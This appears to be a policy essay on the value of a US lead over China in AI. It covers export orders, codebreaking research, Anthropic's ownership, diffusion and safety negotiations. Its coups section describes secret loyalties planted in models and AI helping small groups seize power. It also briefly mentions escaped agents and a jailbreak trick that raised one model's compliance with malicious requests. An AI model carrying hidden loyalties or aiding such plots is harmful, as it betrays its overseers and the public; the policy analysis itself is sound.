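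Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone, including Americans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days. The order's legal basis was doubtful, because officials had never before used export controls to decide who could merely use an AI model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), but Anthropic still obeyed it.

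A quieter dispute concerned codebreaking research. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused.

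On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government, consulted it about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

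Codebreaking has long been one of governments' most closely guarded activities. Here, private companies made the discoveries and then told the NSA. Their cooperation is good evidence that an American company's breakthrough would reach the American government quickly. It is weaker evidence that the government would control the breakthrough, because the administration made a request and the companies publicly defended continuing the research.

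The NSA has more influence than the public can see. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, a laboratory could not easily release a dangerous model against the government's wishes, though officials can only judge the models they know about.

The events of 2026 therefore partly support the claim that a national company's lead is a national lead. Washington can keep a company's best models from foreigners and delay their release, which may matter a great deal for staying ahead of China. Making a company do work it objects to is harder. A president who believed a decisive advantage was within reach would probably push much further than Hegseth did, and Congress might pass whatever law he needed. But a seven-month lead leaves little time to compel a company without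 disrupting its research.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic published its planned ownership structure in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the company's seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. On those matters, the co-founders could outvote the US government even if it bought every publicly traded Anthropic share.

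The main exception is the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), the trust chose four of the seven before the listing. Ordinary shareholders chose two, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and preferred investors chose one. One of the trust's seats was vacant in October, and Dario Amodei could break a tie.

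The trust has less power than its share of the board suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. According to Lichtenberg, the founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

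These rules matter for the competition between countries because Anthropic wants to automate AI research. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Seven founders and a board that the public did not elect could therefore decide whether to start a process that might produce a decisive lead or an uncontrollable AI. They must still obey the law, but Congress has not required them to get anyone else's permission first.

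Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their special vote.

### Who gets the gains

Anthropic's suppliers have a claim on much of its future income. The company has committed to $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at about $800 billion, nearly six times the $141 billion it has raised. Much of that money will go to American cloud and chip companies, but those companies pay factories in Taiwan and equipment makers in the Netherlands and Japan.

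Some of the owners are foreign too. Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds have invested in Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in OpenAI. OpenAI is also a partner in a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi. A data centre abroad brings the host country construction work, electricity sales and perhaps taxes. It also gives the host some control, since a government can cut off the power or seize the building.

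Customers may gain more than anyone. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, mainly because competitors copied them and prices fell. For AI, the American share of the total benefit is roughly:

US share = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × *u*

Here *k* is the share of the benefit that AI companies keep, *a* is the part of that which stays in the United States, and *u* is American users' share of everything else. Suppose *u* is 19%, the American share of ChatGPT's traffic, and *a* is 70%. If *k* is 2%, the United States gets about 20% of the benefit. If the companies could keep half of it, the American share would be about 45%. (Traffic is a rough guide, because an American law firm may gain more from an hour of use than a student in a poorer country.)

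A company could keep half the benefit only if it had no close competitor, so the national prize would be largest when the money went to the company Washington would find hardest to replace.

The government would then have to tax it. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, but companies can deduct the cost of research and new data centres, and AI companies spend heavily on both. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI replaced workers and their pay fell, the government could collect less tax even as the country grew richer, until Congress changed the system, and many Americans might see little benefit.

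### Who would answer for the harm

The Pentagon dispute was partly about who should be responsible for limiting the military's use of Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, which would leave Congress and the courts to set the limits. Anthropic thought surveillance law was out of date, and it knew its model's weaknesses better than the department did. But it could not see how the military used Claude, so it could not have told whether anyone had broken its rules.

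The public would find it harder still. Military uses of AI are often secret, and so are some of the government's orders to the companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Washington did not publish its June order to Anthropic. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor that builds military equipment to the government's specifications can also often avoid liability for a faulty design.

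Other countries might not distinguish between an American company and the US government. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directs or controls them. But if an escaped OpenAI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have little reason to believe that Washington was not involved, especially after learning that the NSA reviews unreleased models. The United States could therefore face retaliation for a private company's accident.

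### How Beijing directs its companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies too, but the Communist Party has more ways to direct them. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist with intelligence work. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public AI services with the country's internet regulator. State bodies also hold "golden shares", small stakes that come with special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

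Chinese companies also know what can happen if they resist. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. A Chinese laboratory that refused to help the army could not expect to fight the government in two courts, win in one of them and list its shares while the case continued, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

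If a Chinese laboratory built a decisive system, Beijing could probably take control of it faster than Washington could if an American laboratory built one. But Party leaders may also use their power in ways that slow down the laboratories they hope will win. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025, and technical problems with the chips then delayed the model. Officials wanted to promote a domestic supplier, while the company wanted the best hardware, and official pressure couldn't fix the chips.

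Their control is also incomplete. China has dozens of developers, some of which train their models in foreign data centres. Once a company releases a model's weights, neither it nor the party can decide who uses them.

The gains from Chinese AI would cross borders as well. Users abroad can run Chinese open-weight models without paying the developer. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch company that South Africa's Naspers controls. Beijing could redirect more of the profits than Washington could, through taxes, state investment or pressure on companies to donate. It would be less accountable for how it used them, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and voters cannot remove the government.

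### When the winner is a small group

Amodei has warned about companies like his own. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists who might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres and, as the next tier of risk, AI companies themselves. These companies have the data centres, the best models and the most expertise, and some of them talk to many millions of people every day. He added that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, which makes an open seizure of power harder.

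Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought explained how AI could remove some of those obstacles in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed officials as well as soldiers, and any of them could refuse. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 20% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all 20 go along is only about 1%. If AI does enough of the work that the plot needs only three people, the chance rises to about 51%.

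Davidson and his colleagues worry most about three developments. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helped to train. A few people could have exclusive use of AI far better at hacking, strategy or weapons design than anything available to others. The plotters could be company executives, military officers or a head of government, possibly working together.

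The third possibility became more topical on 24 November 2026, when Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models from criminals and make distillation impossible, but it would give a few people abilities that nobody else had. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

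Nothing in that report suggests that anyone is planning to seize power, and today's models would probably not be enough to do it with. Several American companies are close to the frontier, so each could help to expose or resist a plot at another. Those who believe in a decisive lead expect an intelligence explosion, which would weaken this protection because one company might pull away from the rest before outsiders understood what it had.

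State control would not remove the danger, because a president could also use AI to seize power. If AI systems that obeyed only the president replaced soldiers and civil servants, the president could ignore Congress and the courts without anyone's help. Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance would then look more valuable than it did to Hegseth. But a private company's founders are not obviously safer in control of AI, since nobody elected them.

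Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several groups. In the United States, those groups might include the company, the military, Congress and the courts. These measures would take time and expose secrets to more people. A government that believed it was seven months from losing everything to China would be tempted to skip them, leaving the most powerful technology in the world with whoever was already running it.

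## If no lead is decisive, what is a temporary lead worth?

A government would have less reason to skip safeguards if it expected a long contest in which losing one round was not fatal. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks the United States is in that kind of contest. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he says Washington agrees on the need to compete with China but not on the end state it wants. Some Americans favour the Cold War strategy of containing the rival and waiting for it to collapse. Kahl considers that infeasible and probably reckless, because China is "not going anywhere". If he is right, the value of a lead depends on what the leader can gain from it in a few months, and on how much of that gain it keeps once the rival has caught up.

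### Several contests at once

In July 2025 Kahl and Jim Mitre described five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The first is to build the best models. The next three are to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try to avoid. They thought the United States had a narrow lead in the first race and was in a far weaker position in the others.

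Kahl took this further in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026). He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines and factories. The split is already visible in robots. Kahl says in the podcast that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States.

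Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) writes that they want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other industries. Chinese companies therefore focus on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them and building them into physical products, while the state pushes for self-sufficiency in chips. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.

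But China did not choose all of these priorities freely. Chan says Chinese laboratories work hard on efficiency largely because they lack chips and money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AGI. With more chips, Chinese companies might compete much more like American ones.

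Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* warns that American spending on data centres could pull the rest of the economy into a "giant, risky bet on AGI".

### Better models or wider use?

Anthropic names four fronts in the competition: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. It puts intelligence first because it expects better models to shift the balance of power most and to attract customers. Kahl and Mitre put more weight on use, because they think being first may not be decisive and victory will depend on who uses the technology most effectively.

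Alvin Graylin goes furthest in this direction in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, arguing that models are becoming a commodity. In 2025 the most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month, and the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 cost about a tenth as much as their American rivals. Both sides have interests. Anthropic sells frontier models, and Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

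The value of a temporary lead depends on the task. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's free Qwen models because they are fast, cheap and good enough. A slightly better model would add little there. But China's Kimi K3 failed completely at a kind of attack on the Chrome browser that the best American models could carry out, and wide adoption can't make up for such a failure. For most of the economy, adoption probably matters more than a few months' lead in models, but for hacking and AI research, having the best model may matter most.

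Graylin also compares the two countries to hunters in a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China catches hares by putting ordinary AI to use. The comparison assumes that no country can build and control superintelligence by itself, which people who want to race deny. It better describes the risk that the United States spends trillions of dollars on superintelligence and doesn't get it.

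### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and defend it in a newsletter of the same name. They call AI "normal" because they expect it, like earlier technologies, to change society only as people put it to use. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity.

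In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of delaying upgrades are well known.

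Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

Self-improving AI would not change their conclusion, because a model can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. If they are right, a short lead in models is worth little. A country that takes 20 years to reorganise its economy around AI gains almost nothing from starting seven months early, unless it also reorganises faster than its rival.

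### What the adoption figures show

American companies have been slow to use AI in much of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, finds that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports much higher adoption, at 88% of surveyed organisations. Large companies probably explain much of the difference, since adoption in the Census data reaches 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

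Individuals have moved faster, though many use AI only lightly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of them, about 15% of people, used it daily. In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an earlier estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

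These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has changed most work little so far, but offer less support for their view of how long the change will take. Allen (2026) finds in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that rate, the share would rise from 18% to about 85% in three years. Firms themselves expected slower growth, to 22% within six months, or about 49% a year. At either rate, AI would spread much faster than electricity, which took around four decades to reach 70% of American homes, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*.

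*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects that start gradually need not stay gradual. It also argues that two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are failing: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, human performance in those tasks is further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. But better AI forecasting would not by itself help a hospital reorganise faster.

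The thesis has a bigger weakness when applied to the competition with China. Self-improving AI or cyberattacks could make a lead decisive without the whole economy adopting AI. An AI company can reorganise its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators, as OpenAI has begun to do with its AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They also wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

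A military can lose the benefit of a temporary lead by adopting new models slowly. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that American officers planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If the Chinese army fielded new models immediately, it could be using better AI than those officers had, even with Chinese labs seven months behind.

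### First use of a hacking model

Mythos Preview shows what a company can do with a short lead. Firefox's developers, among the first to use it, fixed far more security flaws than usual. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

The lead was brief, at least among American companies. Graylin says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon matched Mythos at hacking. But the fixes outlast the lead, because a repaired flaw stays repaired until someone rewrites the code. They also protect Chinese users of Firefox, so they don't give the United States a simple advantage over China. They may, however, close holes that Chinese hackers were already using.

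An attacker can also keep some of the benefit of a temporary lead. Malware planted in a network may stay there long after the victim has equally good AI, until somebody finds it. Kahl says China has already put malware into much of America's critical infrastructure, probably for use in a war.

A temporary lead helps defenders more the faster they act. With a seven-month lead, a company that installs the fixes in two months has five months to spare, while one that takes nine months is exposed for two. Kapoor and Narayanan support early testing of new models for this reason, and they expect rival states to match the frontier within months.

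### Time for safety work

A leader could also use its lead to make AI safer. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to allow more time to manage risks. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

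Much of this work would use up little of the lead. Even if everything else stopped, three weeks of extra testing would take about a tenth of a seven-month lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That is plausible for tests and reporting rules, but not for a slowdown long enough to provide the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

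No single company controls the US lead over China. If OpenAI stopped for three months, it would lose customers to Anthropic or Google long before China caught up. American companies can use the lead to work on safety only if they slow down together, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

If the United States used its lead to find a reliable way to control powerful AI, that method would still work after China caught up. The United States would also have good reason to share it, since an uncontrolled Chinese system could harm Americans too.

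### Standards and customers

David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined winning in terms of global adoption rather than AGI. Kahl and Mitre quote him as saying that the United States wins if 80% of the world uses American AI technology, and loses if 80% uses China's. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set the rules before China had comparable models.

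Standards can last far longer than the lead that produced them. More than half of the world's railway track still has the gauge George Stephenson used in England in the early nineteenth century. But British companies no longer earn anything from it, and it didn't keep Britain ahead. A standard is worth more if it spreads a value the leader cares about, such as free speech. Kahl has his students write advice for the president on a crisis in the South China Sea, then asks an American AI model and a Chinese one how China would respond, and gets very different answers.

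Keeping customers for a model is harder than keeping a standard in place. According to Graylin, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models, were Chinese, even though American models were better. While a company's lead lasts, it brings in money that the company can spend on its next model, but buyers who need only last year's abilities will soon find them elsewhere for less.

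Data centres keep customers for longer, since a country that has built one around a supplier's chips can't replace it quickly. The best model may not win these sales. Kahl describes China's offer to poorer countries as AI "in a box": adequate models and chips, along with the power supply, telecommunications and even roads, and state subsidies where private investors would stay away. American companies have concentrated on countries that are rich, populous or important to the supply chain.

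### Bargaining power

Anthropic believes talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The leader can offer more, such as chips and access to models, and can make stronger threats. But this bargaining advantage starts to shrink before the lead does, because a rival that expects to catch up in seven months can wait instead of making a deal.

But the nuclear precedent also shows that a lead may convince the weaker side to catch up before it signs anything. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. This is only one case, so it doesn't prove that equality is better for negotiations.

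An agreement can outlast the US lead if both countries still benefit from it. If China agreed only because it was behind, the agreement would probably not last once China caught up.

### Being first is not enough

Steven Adler, a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that even if the United States built powerful AI first and kept it under control, China could still build its own later. If the Chinese system could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, it would be a serious danger, and a better American system for disrupting Chinese command would not remove it. With a 2% chance of such a disaster each year, the risk over 20 years would be about 33%, whichever country had built powerful AI first.

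Adler concludes that the United States would also need to stop China from ever reaching certain capabilities, which he calls containment, and be able to verify that China had given up trying. China has the same interest in containing the United States. He thinks China might yield only to a truly dominant lead, which is far from assured.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that containment could work even then. They see no physical input to AI that is as hard to get as the enriched uranium nuclear weapons require. Chips are a partial exception, since training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, but they become less of a bottleneck as each level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. Graylin says that some small Qwen models can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. A country that relied on containment would eventually have to monitor far more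 than China's largest data centres.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, so that dangerous AI does less damage wherever it comes from. Adler wants this too, but he would also invest heavily in verification, because researchers have done little work on how a country could prove that it isn't building AGI. The same methods could support an agreement made before either country builds AGI, so that neither would have to trust a winner.
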